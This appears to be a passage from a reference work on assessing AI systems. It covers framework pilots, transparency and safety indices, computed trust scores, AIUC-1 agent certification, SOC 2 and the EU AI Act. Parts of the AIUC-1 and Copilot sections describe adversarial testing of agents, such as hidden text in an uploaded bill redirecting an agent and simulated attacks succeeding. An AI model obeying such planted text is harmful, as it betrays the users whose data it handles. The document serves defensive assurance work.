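The second pilot examined a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. This agency, too, had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers interviewed seven people: a leader, three people who had designed, developed and deployed the tool, and three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected people after a decision, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and this end-user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. They also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions. The researchers did not interview anyone from that group, which has the most at stake.

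The second pilot is a better test of the framework than the first. Kim and colleagues used the first set of interviews to help design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same tool and revised their questions. In the second pilot, they applied a nearly finished framework to a new system. The framework's designers ran both pilots themselves.

A bigger gap is that neither pilot collected data, performance results or documentation from the systems. The interviews could show that users had no way to learn about the housing tool's effects, but not whether it allocated housing well or fairly. The outcome half of the framework therefore remains largely untested. In a real assessment, if lack of access to such records prevented even one outcome rating, the overall grade would be 1.

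### Assessing a system before anyone builds it

The document tool failed for a reason that somebody could have discovered before development began. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one outside assessment may benefit most from having it while deciding what to build. Mistakes are usually cheaper to correct then, and the people who made the decisions are still there to explain them.

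Other research suggests that many organisations have no procedure for making this decision. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and surveyed 28 practitioners. In 85 per cent of the database cases, the organisation had deployed the system before abandoning it. The database mostly covers systems that attracted public attention, so this figure is weak evidence about AI projects in general. Early failures were more common in the survey, but few of the practitioners described any formal process for deciding whether to build. Two projects reached model development even though they lacked reliable correct answers to train or test against.

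The practitioners often abandoned projects for mundane reasons, such as a lack of money, changing priorities or trouble with data. This supports including organisational feasibility in an assessment that might otherwise concentrate on harm. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) similarly argues that promising public-sector systems often stall because the institution cannot govern, operate or sustain them, and that standard model tests do not reveal this. It draws on two AI projects in a public education system, one that measured young pupils' bodies from photographs and one that analysed speech for early signs of learning difficulties. Two cases are too few to establish how common the problem is, but a team could check for it before writing any code.

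An early assessment has limits. Nobody can measure the billing agent's leak rate before the agent exists, so the assessor must rely on plans and forecasts. A cautious assessor might also stop a project that would have worked. And good advice may not change the decision. In the survey by Chappidi and Singh, practitioners described five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned, but the organisations continued with them. One practitioner had warned about fabricated answers, but the client wanted a solution that used AI. The managers behind the document tool wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and they might have ignored an outside assessor too. An early assessment would have more effect if the organisation agreed beforehand not to fund development until it had answered the findings.

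### What six experts thought

The researchers also showed the framework to six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three had worked at large financial services companies, two were lawyers in the car industry and one was a director at a non-profit. Each saw a presentation of about ten minutes and gave an interview of up to an hour and a half.

Most of the experts thought the framework was sound and easy for professionals to learn. One liked that it covers both process and outcome, because people in the field "fight over" which to examine. Another valued a shared idea of "what good looks like", since most of the frameworks the experts knew were internal to companies.

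The experts disagreed about how easily an assessor could make mistakes. Two expected few errors or thought professionals would recover from them. Three warned about gaps in assessors' skills, inconsistent judgments or missing information, and one of these three thought the consequences could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Another expert found the framework too high-level, and one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. None of the experts had used the framework, so their comments are predictions. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and referrals, which may have favoured people sympathetic to the idea.

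The most serious doubt was whether companies would take part. One lawyer could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assessment, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Participants also mentioned the time and cost. In the housing pilot, the interviews alone took between seven and 14 hours, not counting the time needed to analyse them and examine files. Participants' suggestions included versions for particular industries, a focus on high-risk systems, and emails in place of some interviews. Emails would save time but would also let staff coordinate their answers.

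Two experts wanted assessors to work with the company as continuing partners and help it improve. That might persuade more companies to volunteer, but it would bring back the conflict between advising a company and grading it.

In June 2025, the accountancy and consulting firm PwC launched a service that offers independent assurance of AI systems (PwC, 2025). The launch shows that PwC expects companies to pay for outside assessment, but not how many customers it found or whether they would let a bad grade be published. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether publishing reports regularly would put pressure on companies. It could, but it would also give companies with weak systems another reason not to volunteer, unless customers or regulators insisted.

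### The missing evidence of improvement

The framework meets its fifth requirement only in part. Researchers used it in the pilots to find plausible problems, and some professionals interviewed expect it to be useful. Neither the pilots nor the interviews show that an assessed system became better or safer. The document tool was already out of use, and the researchers did not check whether the agency acted on their findings about the housing tool.

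Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a randomised trial that would settle it. Over several years, some organisations would use the framework and carry out its recommendations while others continued as before. The trial should also have two assessors grade the same system independently, because an improvement from grade 2 to grade 3 would mean little if another assessor would have given it a 3 at the start.

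NIST and PwC helped fund the research, PwC through its sponsorship of a centre at Carnegie Mellon. PwC has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that organisations need independent assurance. Nothing in the paper suggests that PwC influenced the findings, many of which show weaknesses in the framework. Still, the next trial would be more convincing if the assessors had neither designed the framework nor worked for a firm that sells assurance.

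## Measuring trust: surveys, public scorecards and computed scores

A customer comparing two billing agents is unlikely to read a certificate, a maturity assessment and 82 ratings for each one. A trust metric gives a single number or grade instead. Some metrics come from surveys of people's attitudes, some from outsiders who score developers, and some from calculations on a system's operating records. All may be labelled "trust", although they measure very different things.

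### Surveys of attitudes

Suppose the billing company asks 1,000 randomly chosen customers, "Would you trust our AI agent to answer questions about your bill?", and 62 per cent say yes. With a sample of that size, the true figure for all customers is probably within three percentage points of that result, so the company has a fairly precise measure of its customers' attitude.

It has learned almost nothing about leaks. Suppose each of these customers has had one conversation with the agent, and the agent reveals a stranger's bill in one conversation in 100. About ten of the 1,000 customers will have seen one, and the strangers will probably never find out. Even if all ten customers changed their answer from yes to no, the result would fall by only one point, less than the survey's margin of error.

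The wording of survey questions also matters, because a customer may trust the agent to give the right payment date but not to keep records private, and a question about "trust" in general would not separate the two. Surveys are still the right way to find out whether customers will use the agent, or whether they understood a published test result.

### Counting disclosures

Public scorecards assess developers rather than attitudes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including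 its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. The team based the indicators on research and its experience with earlier editions, then had outside researchers and an advisory board review them.

The team asked 23 companies to take part. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports for six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each indicator independently and discussed any disagreement. Each company could then challenge its scores or clarify its disclosures, and these responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

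Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final mean score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. AI21 Labs scored 66, Anthropic 46, Amazon 39, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

These scores measure openness, which is useful to outsiders but different from safety. A developer that publishes a long list of serious misuse incidents can earn the point for disclosing them, while one that had a single minor incident and didn't disclose it gets no point. A company can also earn some points without revealing the information requested. For example, if it doesn't know how much energy its cloud supplier used, it can get the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

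### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly and relies more on judgement. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return.

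Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew about. The grades were based on absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A, but the experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

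| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
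| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, the weakest domain, covers how well companies have prepared for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

The overall grade combines test results, published plans, company structure and political positions. The information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A company could reject that call and still run its laboratory carefully.

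The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its reviewers disagreed about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation, which could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak.

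The written findings can be more informative than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to unilaterally pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The ranking alone shows Anthropic in first place with the same C+ as in the previous edition.

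### How weights can reverse a ranking

Anyone who adds up indicators has to decide how much each should count. Wan and colleagues give each indicator one point, so topics with more indicators have more influence on the total. The table compares OpenAI and DeepSeek on the index's 15 largest topics, which include 89 of the 100 indicators, using points calculated from the published percentages.

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
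|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition, data properties and computing power (26 indicators) | 1 | 7 |
| The other 12 topics (63 indicators) | 31 | 20 |
| **Total** | **32** | **27** |
| **Total if data and computing power count double** | **33** | **34** |

A reader concerned about copyright or energy use might reasonably give data and computing power double weight. DeepSeek would then overtake OpenAI, although neither company had disclosed anything new. Equal weighting doesn't avoid the problem, because it can apply to either indicators or topics. Google and Amazon tie at 35 points each on these 15 topics when indicators have equal weight, but Amazon leads by 42 per cent to 40 when topics do.

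The Safety Index gives its six domains equal weight. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an existential safety indicator has, on average, two and a half times as much influence on the overall score as an information sharing indicator. Readers can reweight the domains but not the indicators, because the reviewers graded each domain as a whole. The Transparency Index is easier to recalculate because its team publishes a scored report for each company.

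### Comparing one year with the next

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses the same 100 indicators as the first edition, published in 2023. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because the method changed. Companies could submit new information in 2024, whereas the team used only public information in 2023.

The 2025 edition changed far more. Of its 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones and nine are the same. The team also made some indicators harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point for stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The set of companies also changed, and without the four scored for the first time, the 2025 average would have been about 49 instead of 41.

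Transparency probably declined, as Wan and colleagues conclude from the fall in the average score from 58 to 41, but the averages can't be used to measure by how much. Individual disclosures are better evidence. For example, AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions, in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

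The Safety Index is easier to follow over time because 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition. That edition covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Mistral joined in 2026 and finished last, so it didn't push any other company down the ranking.

Small changes to the indicators can still affect the results. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. xAI got an F in that domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors. It fell from fourth place overall to seventh. It also failed, for the first time, to return the survey. Worse conduct, the new incidents indicator and the missing survey may each have contributed to the fall, but the published scores don't separate their effects.

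### Developers' objections

Among the companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The second excuse is plausible for a small firm but weak for Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, all of which declined. (Wan and colleagues don't identify which company gave which reason.) A third company argued that this sort of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. That is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

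Security is a more serious objection, since publishing details of a company's defences could help someone steal its model. The team replies that its indicator on theft prevention requires too little detail to do much harm. Eight companies earned the point for that indicator, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The team's reply is a good one for that indicator, but it doesn't show that every other disclosure would be equally safe.

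Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. Details of training data could help copyright plaintiffs, and details of computing power could help competitors. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these pressures but conclude that disclosure is largely a company's choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's openness was possible, but IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model could lose more by explaining how it was built.

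Chinese developers could object to the Safety Index on different grounds, because they answer to binding government rules and may have less reason to publish voluntary policies. The institute tries to allow for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law. Reviewers still have to decide whether obeying the law is enough, and they called it "complete passivity" to leave existential safety entirely to the government.

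### From documented controls to a trust score

Neither scorecard shows a customer how a particular billing agent performed last week. Assessing that requires access to the company's own controls and records. *AI Trust Framework and Maturity Model* (Mylrea and Robinson, 2023) was an early attempt to combine trust and maturity in one assessment of this kind. Its model scores each control from 0 to 3.

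- 0: the company has not documented, managed or tested the control.
- 1: it has documented the control.
- 2: a person also actively manages it.
- 3: the company also tests it continuously.

Mylrea and Robinson illustrate the model with a fictitious company, ACME, whose chatbot has lost the confidence of regulators and customers. Some large firms have banned it, partly because they can't tell how it reaches its conclusions. Yet ACME scores 3 for model transparency and accountability, its highest score on the four controls assessed. The score describes how ACME manages the control. It doesn't measure whether outsiders can understand the chatbot or how anyone perceives it, although Mylrea and Robinson describe trust as partly a matter of perception.

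The Trustworthy AI Posture proposal by Lupo and colleagues goes further by calculating its result from tests and operating records. In cyber security, "posture" means how well an organisation's defences are working at a given time. The method has six steps.

1. Management states a claim about the system.
2. Assessors break the claim into objectives for particular parts of the system, and identify what could prevent each objective from being met.
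3. They link each risk to tests or records that produce a success or a failure, such as a daily check or an attempted attack. The share of successes is the test's score.
4. They give each item a weight and a minimum score.
5. Software calculates a weighted average for each risk and objective, and marks it as a pass or a fail.
6. The software repeats the calculation up to the original claim, which gets a green, amber or red status.

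Together, the results for several claims give a profile of one system, and the profiles of many systems give a picture of the whole organisation. Lupo and colleagues want organisations to eventually share these results with regulators and industry bodies, so that outsiders can follow a system's condition without waiting for the next certificate.

### The Copilot example

The worked example uses a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff that is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, and a custom agent called PolicyHelper. The board claims that both tools protect data and resist attacks throughout their life cycle. The assessors divide this claim into two branches, data and user interaction, and set a minimum score of 0.80 for each.

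| Branch | Test | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Files have the right sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Data | Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Data | Logs record every interaction | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Data | Controls block unapproved AI tools | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| User interaction | The agent resists simulated attacks | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| User interaction | Protection against abusive prompts is active | 0.30 | 0.80 |
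| User interaction | Users must pass login and device checks | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The data branch scores 0.85 and passes. The user interaction branch scores 0.77 and fails, because three of ten simulated attacks succeeded. The data branch carries 60 per cent of the total weight, so the overall score is

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818

This is above the board's minimum of 0.80, and the system is rated "Green with Exceptions". The failed branch triggers compulsory repairs.

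Lupo and colleagues recognise that an average can hide a failing part, so they record every exception. This keeps the failure visible, and the security team knows what to fix. But the board claimed that the system resists attacks, and nearly a third of them worked. A green rating for that claim is misleading even with an exception attached, especially if directors see only the colour on a page that lists hundreds of agents.

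The rating is also fragile. If one more of the ten attacks had succeeded, the overall score would have been 0.798, just below the minimum. The paper also describes the method in two ways that would give different results. According to one passage, each item passes its success or failure up to the next level, but in the example the items pass up their scores. If the software passed up only success or failure, the data branch would contribute 0.60 and the failed branch nothing, so the claim would fail with a score of 0.60.

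Another difficulty is that the percentages measure different things. Lupo and colleagues compare their total to a supermarket bill, but the prices on a bill are all in the same currency. An extra percentage point of correctly labelled files may not prevent as much harm as an extra percentage point of attacks resisted, and the weights only record somebody's opinion of how the two compare.

### Who sets the thresholds

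In the Copilot example, the board sets the overall minimum. A board that wanted a green result could set it at 0.75, just as a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can choose a lenient limit on leaks. The method allows outside bodies, such as regulators, to set minimums but doesn't require it.

The minimums also need to be consistent with each other. In a simpler example, the only risk to a claim is that a model's performance deteriorates unnoticed, and the daily check succeeds on 90 per cent of days. The minimum for the risk is 95 per cent, so it fails, but the minimum for the claim is 90 per cent, so it gets a green rating. There are no other results to average, so the claim passes only because management set a lower minimum for it than for the risk it depends on.

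### Claims that leave no records

The Copilot claim is based on an Australian government guideline for organisations to protect their AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data. The board's version mentions protection but omits data quality and origin, and none of the seven tests measures data quality or origin. PolicyHelper could quote an outdated policy to every employee who asked without changing its score. Yet Lupo and colleagues conclude that the result lets management confirm compliance with the guideline.

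The calculation also leaves out human oversight. One of the example's two objectives is that the agent should be subject to human oversight, but the tests under it cover attacks, abusive prompts and login checks, so the score doesn't reflect how good the firm's oversight is or whether it has any.

Such gaps are likely in any score that depends on operating records. The billing company might claim its agent treats customers fairly when they dispute a charge. Its logs would include customers who complained, but not those who gave up and paid because the agent was so unhelpful. The company could interview a sample of customers or hire people to pose as customers with disputed bills. Lupo and colleagues' method could include the results, since it accepts manual evidence, but somebody first has to notice that the evidence is missing and pay to collect it. Until then, the score should list the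 claim as "not measured" rather than omit it.

### What makes a trust metric valid

A valid metric must be defined clearly enough that a reader can tell what would have to change for the number to change. The share of conversations in which version 4 reveals another customer's record meets this requirement, but a trust score of 82 doesn't, because it might improve through safer software, better paperwork or friendlier advertising.

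Scoring also has to be repeatable. The Transparency Index does fairly well here, because its two scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of their 1,300 decisions. The initial scores averaged about 31 out of 100, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57 per cent of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The scorers closed about three-quarters of the gap between that figure and full agreement. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or gave very different grades.

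Scorers can agree and still be wrong if they both missed the same document. When Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with the AI agent's, the agent had found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. A zero for a company that didn't submit a report may therefore mean nobody found the disclosure.

A metric should also be published with its uncertainty. OpenAI's 2.28 in the Safety Index is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3 (the full report prints C in one place and C+ in another). If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, one reviewer raising one grade by a full letter would have added 1 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.024, enough for a C+. The difference between the two grades is therefore too small to mean much. The Copilot score has a bigger problem, because three successful attacks in ten attempts are consistent with a true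 success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, yet the overall score is given to a tenth of a percentage point.

Finally, a metric should be hard to improve without improving the thing it measures. A transparency score meets this test relatively easily, because a company that publishes more useful information to earn points has become more transparent. A computed score meets it less easily when the company chooses the tests, weights and thresholds. If the billing company picks ten attacks, trains its agent to resist those ten and runs them again, its score could rise to 100 per cent even if an eleventh attack still works. Someone outside the product team should therefore set the thresholds before seeing any results, check a sample of the logs and keep some of the attacks secret.

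## A certificate for AI agents: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents under which outsiders take over part of the testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up that combines certification, auditing and insurance, released it in mid-2025. A company can have a single product, such as the billing agent, certified once testers have attacked the agent and an auditor has examined the controls around it. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard is being positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", a reference to the examination that American accountants carry out on service providers.

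### What the standard requires

AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six categories. The questions in the table are invented examples for the billing agent.

| Category | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep data confidential and handle it properly | Can details from one customer's conversation turn up in another's? |
| Security | Resist attacks and unauthorised access | Can text hidden in an uploaded bill change what the agent does? |
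| Safety | Prevent harmful or unintended actions | Can a customer talk the agent into giving medical advice? |
| Reliability | Behave consistently and recover from errors | Does the agent invent payment deadlines? |
| Accountability | Keep logs and maintain human oversight | Can investigators find out why a customer got a wrong answer? |
| Society | Prevent misuse that could do catastrophic harm | Can someone use the agent to plan a cyber attack? |

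Each requirement is either mandatory or optional. All seven on data and privacy are mandatory, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, which describes how agents can leak data through their answers, tool use or contamination between sessions. The security company Mindgard adds in *AIUC-1 Explained* that documents alone can't satisfy the security, safety and reliability categories, which require adversarial tests. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, the billing company could decide for itself whether to test for prompt injection.

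The standard also requires policies and technical controls. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must log what the agent does where the law permits, tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and have a transparency policy. It must also "implement or document" guardrails against cyber attacks and catastrophic misuse. Under the summary's wording, a company could meet the requirements for the gravest harms with paperwork alone. This is probably because most companies buy their model from a developer that builds in such safeguards, but it leaves the customer relying on the developer's account of them.

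### From scoping to retesting

AIUC shares the work of certification with an auditor, such as the British standards body BSI or the American firms Schellman and Sensiba. For the billing agent, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The company and its auditor define the product, identify who is responsible for it and review its architecture, as Sensiba describes. They might include the agent on the website and leave out a version that answers the telephone.
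2. AIUC helps the company find and close gaps. If nobody has written down who can shut the agent off, the company does so now.
3. AIUC attacks the agent. The tests can involve thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba.
4. The auditor examines the controls. Sensiba lists production code, configuration and logs as evidence, while BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.
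5. If the agent passes, the company gets a certificate. It lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months, as Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a maker of customer-service agents, explains.

Schellman put the tests before the independent audit, so the auditor can see their results. CompliancePoint estimate that a company with AI governance already in place may be able to finish in five to ten weeks. That is quick enough to be practical, but too short to observe a new control for six months. The auditor can read older logs if the company kept them.

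Testing quarterly instead of annually shortens the time an agent can run on an untested model. If the billing company replaces the agent's model the day after a test, the new model may run for almost three months before the next one. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier might not return for almost a year. If companies change models at random times, the average wait under AIUC-1 is about six weeks. But a company that changes its model every quarter could have each one tested only on its last day in use, so the certificate is reassuring only if changing the model also triggers a test.

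AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so it can add new attacks quickly. This matters because MITRE's catalogue can grow by half in a year. But two certificates issued six months apart may represent different requirements, so a buyer comparing two agents needs to know which version each one met.

### Test counts and trustmarks

A few certified companies have published how many tests they underwent. The accountancy firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform aIQ Capture had undergone more than 900 tests, including for hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki and so a weak source, reports more than 2,000 risk scenarios for the automation company UiPath.

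These numbers measure how much work the testers did, but not how many attacks succeeded, how serious the successes were or how many the standard would tolerate. Even a perfect result would support only a modest claim. If testers made 900 independent attempts at the same kind of attack and none succeeded, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that such attacks work less than about once in 300 attempts. If the tests were divided equally among four kinds of failure, the limit for each would be about one in 75. The claim at the start of this reference that the billing agent leaks data in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations needed 30,000 tests without a leak.

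The comparison is a little unfair to AIUC-1, because its testers choose harder prompts than most customers do. An agent that fails on one hostile prompt in 75 may almost never fail in ordinary use. Such tests work well for finding faults that a company can then fix, but much less well for estimating how often customers will come to harm.

Most customers don't even see a test count. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 trustmark on their entries in STAR, its public register of providers' security assessments. The mark makes certified companies easy to find, but it doesn't show whether an agent passed easily or barely. To find out, a customer has to ask the company for the audit report and the test results.

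AIUC is justified in keeping its prompts secret. If it published them, developers could train their agents to resist only those prompts, and attackers could reuse the ones that worked. But this doesn't justify withholding the number of failures in each category, the version tested or the threshold for passing, none of which would help anyone write an attack.

### SOC 2 and the accountants' joint offering

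SOC 2 is one of several reports designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect a customer's financial accounts, SOC 2 reports cover a service provider's information systems, and SOC 3 reports are short public versions of SOC 2. A licensed accountant independent of the provider conducts the examination and gives an opinion, so the provider strictly receives a report rather than a certificate.

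The accountant judges the controls against criteria for security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. Security is always included, and the provider chooses which others to add. As the legal publisher Mondaq explains, a Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated, usually over several months. It also lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions, so it gives more information than a trustmark.

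SOC 2 applies to any technology, so it can miss weaknesses specific to AI. For example, the billing agent's database permission might work perfectly while an attacker persuades the agent to give a customer a false payment address. AIUC-1 requires someone to try such attacks. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for auditors, already has both SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

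On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would combine SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that they call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as launched, but the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

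Pairing the two makes sense because SOC 2 can show that a control stayed in place for months, and AIUC-1 can show what happens when someone attacks the agent. But "comprehensive" overstates what they cover, since neither assesses whether the company should have built the agent, which was the main problem with the document tool in the Carnegie Mellon pilot.

The Journal of Accountancy points out that accountants also work under a licensing regime that requires objectivity and independence. An accountant who breaks its rules can lose their licence. These rules don't bind AIUC, so they would do little to ensure that the adversarial tests are objective and independent if AIUC continues to run them.

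The SOC 2 half of the joint offering may soon change too, so the first customers may see both halves change. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA has proposed updates to the criteria and will take comments until mid-January.

### One company, several roles

AIUC's place in the process is unusual for the owner of a standard.

| Task | Who does it |
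|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the product's scope and the auditor | The company seeking the certificate |
| Help the company close gaps | AIUC |
| Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Audit the controls | The accredited auditor |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |

A strict standard would probably reduce the number of companies that pass, and AIUC profits when more companies take part. This matters even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the billing agent fails against 3 per cent of attacks and AIUC must choose between a limit of 2 per cent and one of 5. With the higher limit, AIUC gains a customer this year, while any resulting harm may appear much later or never come to light.

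AIUC also has a narrower conflict of interest in the second and third steps of a certification, because it advises the company on closing gaps and then tests the result. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving ISO/IEC 42001 clients this kind of help. Separate auditors provide some protection, but AIUC accredits them and the company pays them. By contrast, Sensiba's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from ANAB, an American accreditation body that doesn't own the standard.

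Other people also influence AIUC-1. Schellman's chief executive credits the standard to a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders, though his firm has its own interest in the standard as the first authorised auditor. Many of these leaders presumably buy AI agents, and buyers benefit from strict tests. Still, *AIUC-1*, on the architecture site arc42, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company.

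AIUC also helps fund the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. Wider demand for audits would be good for AIUC's business. That doesn't make AVERI's arguments wrong, but the connection is relevant when judging its recommendations for more auditing.

### How insurance could keep the standard honest

The best answer to the conflict of interest is that somebody pays if a certified agent fails. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London market where groups of investors insure risks.

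Suppose an insurer expects 2 per cent of agents like the billing agent to cause a claim each year, at an average cost of $500,000. The expected cost is $10,000 per policy, and the premium has to be higher to cover expenses and profit. If certified agents cause half as many claims, their expected cost is $5,000, and the insurer can discount their premiums by up to $5,000 without earning less. If certification makes no difference to claims, the insurer loses the full value of every discount. It would then have good reason to demand harder tests or stop giving discounts, and a certificate that no longer lowered premiums would be harder to sell.

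Neely (2026) writes in *AIUC $40m*, a consultant's post about AIUC's latest fundraising, that "The premium becomes the audit." This is too strong, because a premium also depends on how much the policy covers and how badly the insurer wants new customers. A low premium may reflect narrow cover rather than a safe agent. For example, Neely describes a $20 coding agent that might cause $200 million of damage. If its policy paid no more than $1 million, the insurer would bear at most 0.5 per cent of the loss.

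Insurers also respond to claims, which reflect only part of the harm. A customer whose bill the agent shows to a stranger will probably never find out, and so can't claim. The pressure also reaches AIUC only if AIUC shares in the losses. If the Lloyd's investors bear all the losses while AIUC collects fees, AIUC would suffer mainly if the investors withdrew.

Early insurance claims may be hard to learn from. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers never designed conventional policies for AI agents, and that disputes may already be forming. A dispute about whether an old policy covers an agent at all would provide little evidence about whether AIUC-1 makes agents safer.

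Testing that would take many policies. If the true rates were 2 per cent for uncertified agents and 1 per cent for certified ones, an insurer would need to follow about 2,300 of each for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. As with ISO/IEC 42001, careful companies may also be more likely to seek certification. Because AIUC revises the standard every quarter, a year of claims would combine results from several versions.

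## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

A company can do without an AIUC-1 certificate if its customers don't ask for one, but the European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for some AI systems. The Act, a 2024 law, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others, which it classes as high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use in the EU, its provider (the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts its name on it) must complete the assessment, which is a check of the system and the company against the Act's requirements. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, and the first will apply in December 2027.

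The billing agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not answering questions about bills, so the company mainly has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system. Its tool for screening job applicants probably is high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

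### What the provider must have

Articles 9 to 15 and 17 contain the main requirements, which include both duties of the organisation and properties the system must have. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces the original Act, and law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks this year's changes.

| Requirement | Applies to | For the hiring tool |
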